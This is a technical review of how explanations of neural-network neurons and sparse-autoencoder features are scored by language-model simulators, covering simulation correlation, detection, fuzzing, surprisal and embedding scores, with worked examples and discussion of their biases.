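# Scoring explanations of neural network features by activation prediction, with language models in place of human readers

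## Features, explanations and the reasons for replacing human readers

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work consists of labelling units inside the network. Researchers collect text that makes a unit active and write a short description of what that text has in common. They usually test the description by giving it to a reader, who uses only the description to predict where the unit will be active in new text. In older tests of this kind the reader was a person, but now it is almost always another language model. Researchers use the resulting scores to grade single descriptions and to compare whole methods of decomposing networks.

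### From neurons to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each neuron produces a number, its activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds. Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and no short sentence describes them well. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website).

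One likely cause is superposition. The hypothesis is that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own weighted combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but they seldom interfere because most things are absent from most text. Superposition cannot be the whole cause, because neurons still did not become cleanly interpretable when Bricken and colleagues removed it by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time.

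A small calculation shows why training can produce a neuron that fires for more than one pattern. In a simple case, a network has one on/off neuron and sees four equally common patterns, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the network predicts that pattern's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two patterns, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two patterns.

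Researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions, meaning fixed patterns of activity across many neurons. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite the internal state of a larger one. If x is the list of activations in a layer at some token, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is a number that is zero or positive. An encoder computes the f values from x, and a decoder adds up the directions to rebuild x. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt version plus a penalty on the size of the f values, which leaves nearly all of them at zero on any one token. In place of the penalty, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, simply keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero.

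The word *feature* refers to either a single neuron or an SAE direction, and a feature's activation is its value at a given token. Some papers call SAE features "latents".

### One feature and its descriptions

An explanation of a feature can be too broad or too narrow. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI illustrated both errors with a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "active on *stop*" is too broad because it includes bus stops and full stops, while "active on *stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". The example derives from a "don't stop" neuron that Leo Gao found while working on *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI project that first used one language model to label another's neurons on a large scale. Gao noticed that the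 project's explanations tended to be too broad.

Producing and grading such a description involves three roles. The subject model is the network that contains the feature. Researchers run it over a large body of text and record where the feature is active. The explainer sees some of the active excerpts and writes the explanation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), it sees 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. The scorer receives the explanation and new excerpts, without the recorded activations, and predicts the feature's activity. A scorer that predicts a strength for every token is called a simulator; others give a yes or no for each passage. The score measures how well the predictions match the recorded activations. The same model can be both explainer and scorer, and EleutherAI mostly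 used Llama 3 70B for both.

All such scores are based on the idea that a description is good if it lets its reader predict the feature's activation on new text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a feature as a function from inputs to activations, and an explanation as a "human-interpretable approximation" of that function. The explanation should convey both which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. The test text has to be different from the text the explainer saw, or a description that fits only the original excerpts would pass.

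### Measuring the match

Five statistics recur in this literature. Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no such relation. For true activations a and predictions p, with means ā and p̄, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²].

A simulator that predicts exactly half the true activation everywhere still has a correlation of 1. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values.

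The other three apply to yes-or-no predictions. Recall is the share of active examples that the reader accepts as active. Precision is the share of accepted examples that are truly active. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive examples that the reader rejects. Blind guessing scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy.

Suppose there are 100 test passages. The "stop" feature is active in ten of them, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop". Ten more contain "stop" in some other setting, and the remaining 80 do not contain the word. A reader who applies each description to the letter gets these results:

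| Explanation | Passages accepted | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" anywhere | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The broad description is wrong about half the passages it picks out, yet it has much higher balanced accuracy than the narrow one. Adding 900 more passages without the word "stop" raises the broad description's balanced accuracy to 0.995 but leaves its precision at 0.50. Most SAE features are rare in ordinary text, so the choice of test passages strongly affects the scores. Gao and colleagues make a similar complaint about the original simulation score, on which an explanation covering every "stop" did well. They expect the problem to get worse as features become more specific.

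The meanings of precision and recall also differ between papers. The definitions above treat the feature's activity as the truth and the explanation as the predictor. Some studies instead treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out.

### The older test, with people

Researchers were judging explanations by what readers could predict from them before machines were used to label neurons. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a test called forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A model is simulatable if people can predict it in this way, and simulatability became a common standard for many kinds of explanation.

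Accuracy on this test will be high regardless of the explanation's quality if the explanation gives away the answer, or if the model is usually right and the person simply solves the problem. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid both problems. Their subjects were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and the models to be predicted classified film reviews as positive or negative and people as earning more or less than $50,000. In the forward test, each participant studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted the model's output on new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and predicted again. Hase and Bansal judged the explanations only by the change in accuracy. They also balanced the test cases between the model's correct answers and its mistakes, so that knowing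 the right answer did not help.

Few of the five explanation methods showed a clear benefit. LIME, which approximates a model near one input by a simple weighted sum, raised participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data but only about 1 point on the reviews, which is well within the noise. Participants' ratings of explanation quality did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Asking people whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it, and even the test means little without a baseline from readers who had no explanation.

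Feature scoring changes this test in two ways. The reader predicts a number inside the network instead of the network's output, and the reader is a language model instead of a person. The wider simulatability literature has also made the second change. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 use explanations to predict another model's answers to yes-or-no questions, because human evaluation was too slow and expensive for routine use. It offered the benchmark as a complement to human evaluation, not a replacement. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for the shift and adds that changing the simulator changes what the test evaluates.

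### Too many features to read

The main reason to replace human readers is that there are too many features for people to explain and score. In May 2023 OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, which was already an old and small model. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and simulated the neurons. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

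SAEs multiplied the number of units to explain. Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in their main analysis and up to 131,072 in others. The full set of features that an SAE learns is called its dictionary. A year after OpenAI's release, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. About 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary were "dead", meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million to explain.

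At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need two and a half years for the GPT-2 neurons and about a century for those 12 million. A minute is a low estimate, since a prediction test asks for judgements on dozens of passages. Large human studies do exist. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) released more than 130,000 human responses on units in image models. Because such experiments are expensive, the release was intended partly to help others build automated measures that agree with human judgement. Using language models is much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 for earlier automated methods.

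Speed matters as well as cost. Researchers want scores while they are still adjusting an explainer's prompt or choosing between two ways of training an SAE, and may want them again after every change. Paulo and colleagues list such uses alongside grading individual explanations.

The arithmetic only rules out having people read every feature. People can still read a few hundred, and a random sample of that size would be enough to estimate how understandable a dictionary is on average. The arithmetic also gives no reason to expect a model to earn the same score on a feature as a person would.

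### Three claims that a score may support

A high score is direct evidence only that a particular scorer, given a particular explanation, predicted a feature's activations well on particular text. Researchers also use it to support three broader claims, which are worth distinguishing.

One claim is that the explanation describes the feature accurately. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the strict form of this claim, which is that the neuron is active on all and only the inputs that fit the explanation. When they tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons against that standard, even the most confident ones had high error rates. Accuracy in this sense concerns only the text that activates a feature, not what the feature then does to the model's output.

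Another claim is that some competent reader can use the explanation. The score tests this claim most directly, because the scorer is such a reader, provided it succeeded by using the explanation and not some other clue in the test. A low score is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a weak scorer as much as a bad explanation. EleutherAI found that scores for the same explanations changed with the size of the scoring model.

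The last is that a human reader can use the explanation, and neither of the others is enough to establish this. Mills and colleagues give the extreme case of an "explanation" that is just a copy of the model's weights, which would allow perfect prediction but convey almost no understanding. A milder case for the "stop" feature is "cessation verb governed by a contracted negative auxiliary". This is close to accurate, and a language model or a linguist could apply it, but many people could not. In 2023, OpenAI raised the harder possibility that some neurons represent single concepts that humans do not understand or have no words for.

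*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) similarly distinguishes faithfulness, which concerns how an explanation relates to the model, from intelligibility, which concerns how it relates to a person. It argues that forward simulation with human participants can give evidence of both, with some caveats, and that either is hard to claim from an evaluation without humans. Doshi-Velez and Kim were more permissive, and thought measures without people were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model under study. By that standard, a scorer's success can count as evidence of human understanding only after someone has compared model readers with human readers on the same features.

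## Simulation: predicting an activation for every token

Bills and colleagues introduced the simulation score, which is based on a predicted activation for every token, in their 2023 study of GPT-2 XL's neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still describes their method as the dominant framework for automated interpretability.

### Choosing the passages

The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) report that Bills and colleagues ran the subject model on 50,000 excerpts and based each neuron's explanation on the 20 that activated it most. Each excerpt was 64 tokens long. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that GPT-4 received five excerpts for each neuron.

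GPT-4 received each excerpt as a column of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one. The activations were rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10 so that neurons with very different natural ranges shared the same scale. Bills and colleagues also tried random excerpts at this step, but excerpts with high activations led to better explanations.

GPT-4 then simulated the neuron on new text. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that this test used five to ten excerpts. So few excerpts make a poor test if they are all chosen at random, because most neurons are rarely active and the excerpts may contain no strong activation to predict. Polysemantic neurons are also a problem because they are hard to describe briefly.

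Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mix of excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and excerpts drawn at random. An explanation that describes only the neuron's strongest behaviour can score well on this mix. Atkinson and Feucht explain the choice as a way to test the method on the assumption that someone will eventually solve polysemanticity. But a scorer may be able to tell the two kinds of excerpt apart without using the explanation.

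### Getting numbers out of a language model

The simulator's prompt opens with a few examples, each with an explanation of another neuron and that neuron's activations on some text. The prompt also includes a note that most activations will be 0. The explanation being tested and a new excerpt follow, and the model predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each token in the excerpt.

A language model's raw output is a probability for every token that might come next. Programmers usually handle these probabilities as logarithms, known as log-probabilities. The simulator's prediction s is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability P(k) that the model gives to each number k:

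s = Σ k·P(k) / Σ P(k)

Suppose at the word "stop" the model gives a probability of 0.02 to "0", 0.06 to "8" and 0.12 to "10", and the remaining 0.80 to tokens that are not numbers. Dividing each number's probability by their total, 0.20, gives weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The prediction is the weighted average, 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4. This average can reflect uncertainty, since a model that gives equal weight to 0 and 10 predicts 5.

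OpenAI's released code has more than one way to obtain the probabilities. The fast way handles a whole excerpt at once. The prompt lists every token of the excerpt with the word "unknown" in place of its activation, and the model generates no text. As the model processes the prompt, it computes the probabilities of possible next tokens at every position, and the program looks up those of the numbers wherever the prompt has "unknown". The worked examples also show "unknown" in place of their first activations and then switch to real numbers, so a number is always a plausible continuation. Much of the probability may still go to "unknown" itself, so the formula divides by the total for the numbers.

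This trick requires access to log-probabilities for the prompt, because the predictions never appear in generated text. Many providers do not offer that access, and Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that the requirement rules out most proprietary models as simulators.

The slow method uses a separate prompt for each token, containing the text up to that token, and the model answers with a single number. OpenAI's program still averages over the probabilities, but needs them only for one generated token. If they were unavailable, a researcher could use the number the model wrote instead.

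In a later variant, which uses no log-probabilities, the model sees the full excerpt and a list of its tokens with blank activations, and rewrites the list with the blanks filled in. Each number it writes can influence the next ones. When predicting a token's activation, the model can also read the text after that token, even though the real activation depends only on the text up to it. If the rewritten list has the wrong number of tokens, the program records a prediction of zero for the entire excerpt, so a copying mistake counts against the explanation.

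| Variant | Prompts per 64-token excerpt | Source of the prediction | Text visible for each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | Probabilities inside the prompt | Up to the token |
| Token by token | 64 | Probabilities for one generated token | Up to the token |
| Written list | 1 | Numbers that the model writes | The whole excerpt |

In some recent studies, the model writes its predicted activations directly as numbers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) prompts Google's Gemini Flash with a description and several pieces of text, and asks it to return only a list of numbers between 0 and 10.

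### From predictions to a score

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations. An equivalent way to write the formula makes it easier to see how the score behaves. Subtract the mean from each true activation a and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around their mean. Call the result z(a), and do the same for each prediction p. Over N tokens,

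r = (1/N) Σ z(aᵢ)·z(pᵢ).

A token adds to the score when its activation and its prediction are both above average or both below.

Suppose every prediction p changes to c·p + d, where c is positive. The mean changes in the same way, so d cancels out and each prediction's distance from the mean becomes c times as large. The standard deviation also becomes c times as large, so c cancels in the division. Every z(p) stays the same, and so does the score. The method needs this property because the scale from 0 to 10 is arbitrary and the explanation contains no information about the neuron's natural range.

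Bills and colleagues pooled the tokens of all test excerpts before computing the correlation. Averaging the correlations of separate excerpts would give a different result. For example, suppose a neuron peaks once at 10 in one six-token excerpt and once at 2 in another, and is zero on every other token. A simulator that correctly predicts the zeros but predicts 10 at both peaks has a correlation of 1 on each excerpt. On the pooled tokens its correlation is about 0.81, because it predicted 10 where the activation was only 2. Pooling also makes it possible to include excerpts in which the feature is zero throughout. The activations in such an excerpt don't vary, so its correlation alone is undefined.

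*SAGE* (2025), which presents an agent-based system for explaining SAE features, averages the correlations over held-out excerpts with high, medium and low activations instead of pooling. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with pooled ones, even for the same feature.

A neuron's correlation score also says nothing about what the neuron does to the network's output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the same explanation would fit both. Bills and colleagues' gold standard was a more expensive test called ablation scoring. In this test, researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measure how much its next-token probabilities change. They compare this with the change from replacing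 the activations with their mean:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from the unaltered model's output. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0. Scale matters in this test because activations twice as large as they should be would disturb the network. Oikarinen and Weng later used a version of the test, first fitting a multiplier and an offset to the simulated values.

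Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation scoring, which they found to be a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring. But a high correlation does not guarantee that an explanation captures a neuron's effects. Huang, Geiger and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 XL's neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations had "little to no causal efficacy".

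### How a broad explanation can score 1

The "stop" feature, which is active only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", shows how much the score depends on the test text. If each word of "please don't stop the bus stop" is one token, a simulator that applies the explanation "the word *stop*" literally will predict activation on both uses of "stop", although the feature is active only on the first.

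| | please | don't | stop | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The means are 10/6 and 20/6. The products of the deviations add up to 66.7, and the squared deviations add up to 83.3 for the activations and 133.3 for the predictions. The score is

r = 66.7 / √(83.3 × 133.3) ≈ 0.63.

If the phrase ends at "bus", the text no longer contains the case that the explanation gets wrong. The predictions then match the activations exactly and the score is 1, although the explanation is no more accurate than before.

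A test set of realistic size has the same problem. Suppose it has five active excerpts and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. Each active excerpt contains "stop" once, after "don't" in three of them and after "won't" in the other two. The random excerpts don't contain the word. The broad explanation "the word *stop*" is wrong but scores 1. The narrow explanation "*stop* after *don't*" is also wrong, and it scores 0.77 because it misses two of the five active tokens.

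Random excerpts will rarely expose the broad explanation, although that is their purpose. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, five random excerpts have about a 3% chance of containing it. Even if it appears once among them, the broad explanation still scores 0.91.

These results follow from the fact that, when activations and predictions are all-or-nothing and active tokens are rare, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall), with both counted over tokens. False alarms and misses therefore lower the score in the same way. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall. By this formula, the bias comes from the test text, because passages chosen for activating the feature offer many chances to miss an activation and few to raise a false alarm. In text where half the occurrences of "stop" were false alarms, the broad explanation would score only about 0.71.

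The score also depends on the simulator. A cautious simulator might predict 5 for the second "stop" in the six-word phrase, because neurons are often more specific than their descriptions. The score would then rise from 0.63 to 0.88 with no change to the explanation.

### The results of 2023

Choi and colleagues cite an average score of only 0.151 for the original study. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, a blog post, reports that 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, scored above 0.7. OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. It added that most neurons scoring this high were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting neurons.

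Bills and colleagues varied each part of the system to find out what kept the scores low. Scores rose slowly with the size of the explainer, but even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. Larger simulators were more accurate but did not match human performance.

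Scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested this might be because scores were lower in later layers. Training models with different activation functions, the formulas that determine a neuron's output from its input, improved the scores.

The best evidence that the choice of unit was part of the problem came from a search for directions that are easier to explain. The search began with random directions in layer 10 and alternated between two steps. First, GPT-4 explained a direction and simulated its activations. Then the researchers held those predictions fixed and adjusted the direction to increase the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. With the predictions fixed, the correlation changes smoothly with the direction, so standard gradient methods can find the adjustment.

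The final directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer. That average is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons in the original results. GPT-4 could therefore score well when the unit suited a short description. The search fitted each direction to its explanation, so the scores do not establish whether GPT-2 uses these directions for anything.

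Some later work changes the form of the explanation instead. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a polysemantic neuron's behaviour into clusters, such as one for causation and another for prepositions, and interprets each cluster separately.

### Simulators trained for the task

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, wanted to compare many candidate descriptions for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Prompted simulation was too slow for this, even when it predicted activations for all tokens at once, because only a large model could do the task from instructions alone, and the worked examples, separators and placeholders made the prompt long.

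They instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this one task. The input is a description followed by ordinary text. At each token, the model predicts an activation level from 0 to 10 rather than the next token.

A simulator should ideally be trained on accurate descriptions, but Choi and colleagues were building one to find such descriptions. They therefore trained it in two stages. They first trained an initial simulator on about 2,100 neurons, pairing each excerpt with a description picked at random from those an explainer had proposed. They then used this simulator to select the best description for each of 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained the final simulator on the selected descriptions.

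The scoring followed the 2023 procedure. For each neuron, the test set pooled all tokens from the 20 most active held-out excerpts and five random ones. The random excerpts were meant to penalise broad descriptions, but the arithmetic for "stop" suggests that five would penalise only very broad ones.

Scores can distinguish between candidate descriptions of the same neuron. Five descriptions of one neuron in the last layer scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best was a list of word fragments including "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The one that scored 0.04 referred to "specific delimited terms", which gives a simulator almost no information about which tokens activate the neuron.

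For the full database, the group sampled 25 descriptions per neuron, separately for positive and negative activations, and kept the one with the highest score. The highest of many scores tends to be inflated, because some descriptions score well on the test text by chance. The effect was small here, as scores on fresh text differed by only 0.04 on average.

Choi and colleagues also compared these descriptions with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and scored higher on 75 of the neurons. The expert was one of the researchers, chosen from four people for consistently high scores, and could check the simulator's score and revise, so this was a stronger human baseline than an untrained annotator would provide. But the expert tried about three descriptions per neuron, compared with 25 for the automated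 method, and the simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the automated ones.

To allow for that last advantage, the group scored the same descriptions again with a prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using the method of Bills and colleagues. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The automated descriptions still scored higher, so by this measure automated explanations had caught up with a skilled person's within about 18 months of OpenAI's study. The absolute scores are much less informative, since changing the simulator lowered the scores of identical descriptions by more than a third. The gap between 0.61 here and 0.151 for GPT-2 XL doesn't measure progress either, because the subject model, test text, number of candidates and simulator all differ.

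Choi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may also teach the simulator links between wording and activations that a human reader would not make.

Newer simulators extend the approach beyond neurons. One from Transluce, dated December 2025 in its public list of models, predicts where features inside Llama-3.1-8B will be active. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses simulator scores to evaluate models trained to describe SAE features. It also measures how similar their descriptions are to an existing set of labels, which it treats as correct. Those labels have an average simulator score of only 0.43, and some of the trained explainers score higher, so an explainer that reproduced the labels perfectly would not have the best simulator score.

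### Simulating neurons in image models

Oikarinen and Weng extended simulation to image models in 2024. Their simulator is SigLIP, a model that measures how well a piece of text matches an image. It turns a concept c and an image x into two lists of numbers, T(c) and I(x), and combines them by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The simulator converts this match into a probability that the concept is present:

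P(c | x) = σ(α·[T(c)·I(x)] + β)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng set α and β using labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, to make the probabilities agree with human labels. For an explanation with one concept, the predicted activation is this probability. Their own explanations are weighted sums of concepts, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, and the prediction is the same weighted sum of probabilities. Each image gets one prediction, and the score is the correlation over held-out images.

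Some researchers argue that the explainer and the simulator should be different models, unlike in the original study. If one model does both jobs, it could describe a neuron using a misunderstood concept or a private code and still predict the activations well. Oikarinen and Weng used two different SigLIP models, so neither predicted activations from its own explanations, but two models of the same family may still share misunderstandings.

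They also tested explanations on images from the whole range of activations. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they measured each neuron's effect by setting its activation to zero and recording the change in accuracy and loss. The 100 most activating images out of 50,000 accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's total effect on average. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The explanation "snow" would do well on that neuron's top images but miss much of its behaviour. Existing explanations performed poorly on the full range, and the weighted sums had ablation scores more than three times as high.

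This form of simulation is still in use. *LINE* (2026), a paper on a method for explaining vision neurons, scores its descriptions with the same SigLIP simulator on ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scene images.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) is closer to the original method for text. Vision-language models represent an image as visual tokens, each tied to a region of the image. GPT-4o explains a neuron from images altered to show where the neuron is active, and a simulator then predicts an activation for every visual token of an image. If GPT-4o describes a neuron as related to lamps, the simulator has to predict which regions of the image activate it, as well as whether the image activates it at all.

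## Detection and fuzzing: sorting examples by whether the feature is active

A simulator has to predict how strongly the feature activates on every token. This takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually score simulations on only a few excerpts per feature. For SAE features, Paulo and colleagues proposed giving the scorer the simpler task of judging whether the feature is active at all. They called their two main versions of this test detection and fuzzing.

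### The explanation as a yes-or-no classifier

According to Paulo and colleagues, most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the text. For such a feature, knowing where the activation is above zero provides much of the information needed to predict it. They argue that a crude predictor could capture most of the variance in the activations by outputting the feature's average active value wherever it predicts activity and zero everywhere else.

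A short calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction q of tokens, and its activations on those tokens have mean m and standard deviation s. If the crude predictor always knows where the feature is active, it captures this share of the variance:

(1 − q)m² / [(1 − q)m² + s²]

When q is small, the share is close to 1 / [1 + (s/m)²]. If s is half of m, the share is 80%, and the predictor's correlation with the true activations is 0.89. If s equals m, the share is 50% and the correlation is 0.71. For rare features, the argument therefore depends mainly on how much a feature's strength varies while it is active, and hardly at all on exactly how rare the feature is.

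A yes-or-no score ignores how strongly the feature activates. Oikarinen and Weng's image neuron responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals. The explanation "snow or dogs" could do very well on a yes-or-no test, even though it doesn't indicate which of the two activates the neuron more.

Simulation scores are based mostly on passages that activate the feature, although almost all text does not activate it. A classifier has to reject inactive passages as well as accept active ones, and Paulo and colleagues consider telling the two apart more important than predicting exact activation strengths. Yes-or-no answers are also short, so it is practical to test an explanation on hundreds of passages.

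### Detection

Paulo and colleagues run the subject model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. They divide a feature's active passages into ten equal groups by activation strength and draw ten passages from each group. To these 100 active passages, they add 100 on which the feature is inactive.

The scorer receives the explanation and five shuffled passages at a time, with nothing to indicate where the feature might be active. It returns a one or a zero for each passage. The prompt also contains worked examples, one of which uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The sample answer labels a passage about a tight end and another about tackles and guards as matches, but not one about a defensive end. These labels don't follow the explanation literally, and a scorer that learns from them may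 not follow explanations literally either.

Sampling from all ten deciles makes the test harder than using only the strongest activations. EleutherAI observed in its first description of the method, in July 2024, that weak activations tend to be less related to the feature's apparent meaning and are harder to score. An explanation that fits only the strongest passages will therefore miss many of the others.

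The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. With 100 passages of each kind, this is the same as ordinary accuracy. The 2024 version used 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones, so a scorer that accepted everything would have had an ordinary accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

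In the 2025 study, explanations that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for features of Google's Gemma 2 9B had a median detection score of 0.74. Random explanations had a median of 0.51.

### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, named after a software testing technique, some tokens in each passage are marked with double angle brackets. In a correctly marked passage, the brackets surround tokens on which the feature is active, and the scorer has to decide whether each passage is correctly marked. The scorer is prompted to accept a passage only if every marked token fits the explanation. It only has to check the marked tokens, whereas a simulator has to find the active ones itself.

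Fuzzing also needs wrongly marked passages, which researchers have produced in different ways. In 2024 EleutherAI drew seven active passages from each decile, marked five correctly, and marked inactive tokens in the other two. The number of wrong marks matched the average number of marks per passage. The context was right and only the marks were wrong, so the scorer had to tell the active tokens from their neighbours. Scorers did this very badly. EleutherAI suggested that the task might be too hard, and found the poor result worrying because it had chosen the wrong tokens at random.

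A later version of fuzzing takes its negatives from text that does not activate the feature. The *eleuther_fuzz* score on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations, uses 100 active passages, ten from each of ten quantiles, and 100 inactive passages with random tokens marked. These negatives should be easier to reject, because usually the passage is about something else and the marked tokens are also wrong.

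*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines the two approaches. The feature is active in three quarters of its fuzzing passages, with the correct tokens marked in half of all passages and the wrong tokens marked in a quarter. In the remaining quarter, the feature is inactive and random tokens are marked. The active passages come only from the stronger half of the activations.

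Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reconstructed the marks in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs. In an active passage, the program marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. For an inactive passage, it bases the number of marks on a count of all active tokens, including weaker ones. Inactive passages in the GPT-2 runs therefore had more marks on average, 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active passages, so counting marks alone can help tell the two apart.

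The names "detection" and "fuzzing" can also refer to different tests. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, detection compares the passages that activate a feature most strongly with random ones, and the fuzzing score uses predictions for individual tokens.

| Test | Active passages, correctly marked if marked at all | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, EleutherAI 2024 | 50, five from each decile | 20 random inactive passages |
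| Fuzzing, EleutherAI 2024 | 50, five from each decile | 20 active passages with wrong tokens marked |
| Detection, Paulo and colleagues | 100, ten from each decile | 100 inactive passages |
| Fuzzing, Neuronpedia | 100, ten from each of ten quantiles | 100 inactive passages with random marks |
| Fuzzing, *Kronecker Factorization* | Half of the test, from the stronger half of activations | A quarter active with wrong marks, a quarter inactive with random marks |
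| Detection, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* | The strongest passages | Random passages |

### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues introduced two cheaper tests of the same yes-or-no question, in which the scorer never gives an explicit answer. (They also proposed intervention scoring, which concerns a feature's effect on the model's output.)

Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the passage itself. The scorer computes the log-probability of passage x after reading the explanation z, and again after reading the uninformative description z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The value of the explanation for that passage is

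log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀).

An explanation's score is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen active passage a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing scores 0.5, as with balanced accuracy.

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model converts the explanation and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is again an AUROC, computed from the similarity between each passage and the explanation. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and a model with 7 billion did not do much better.

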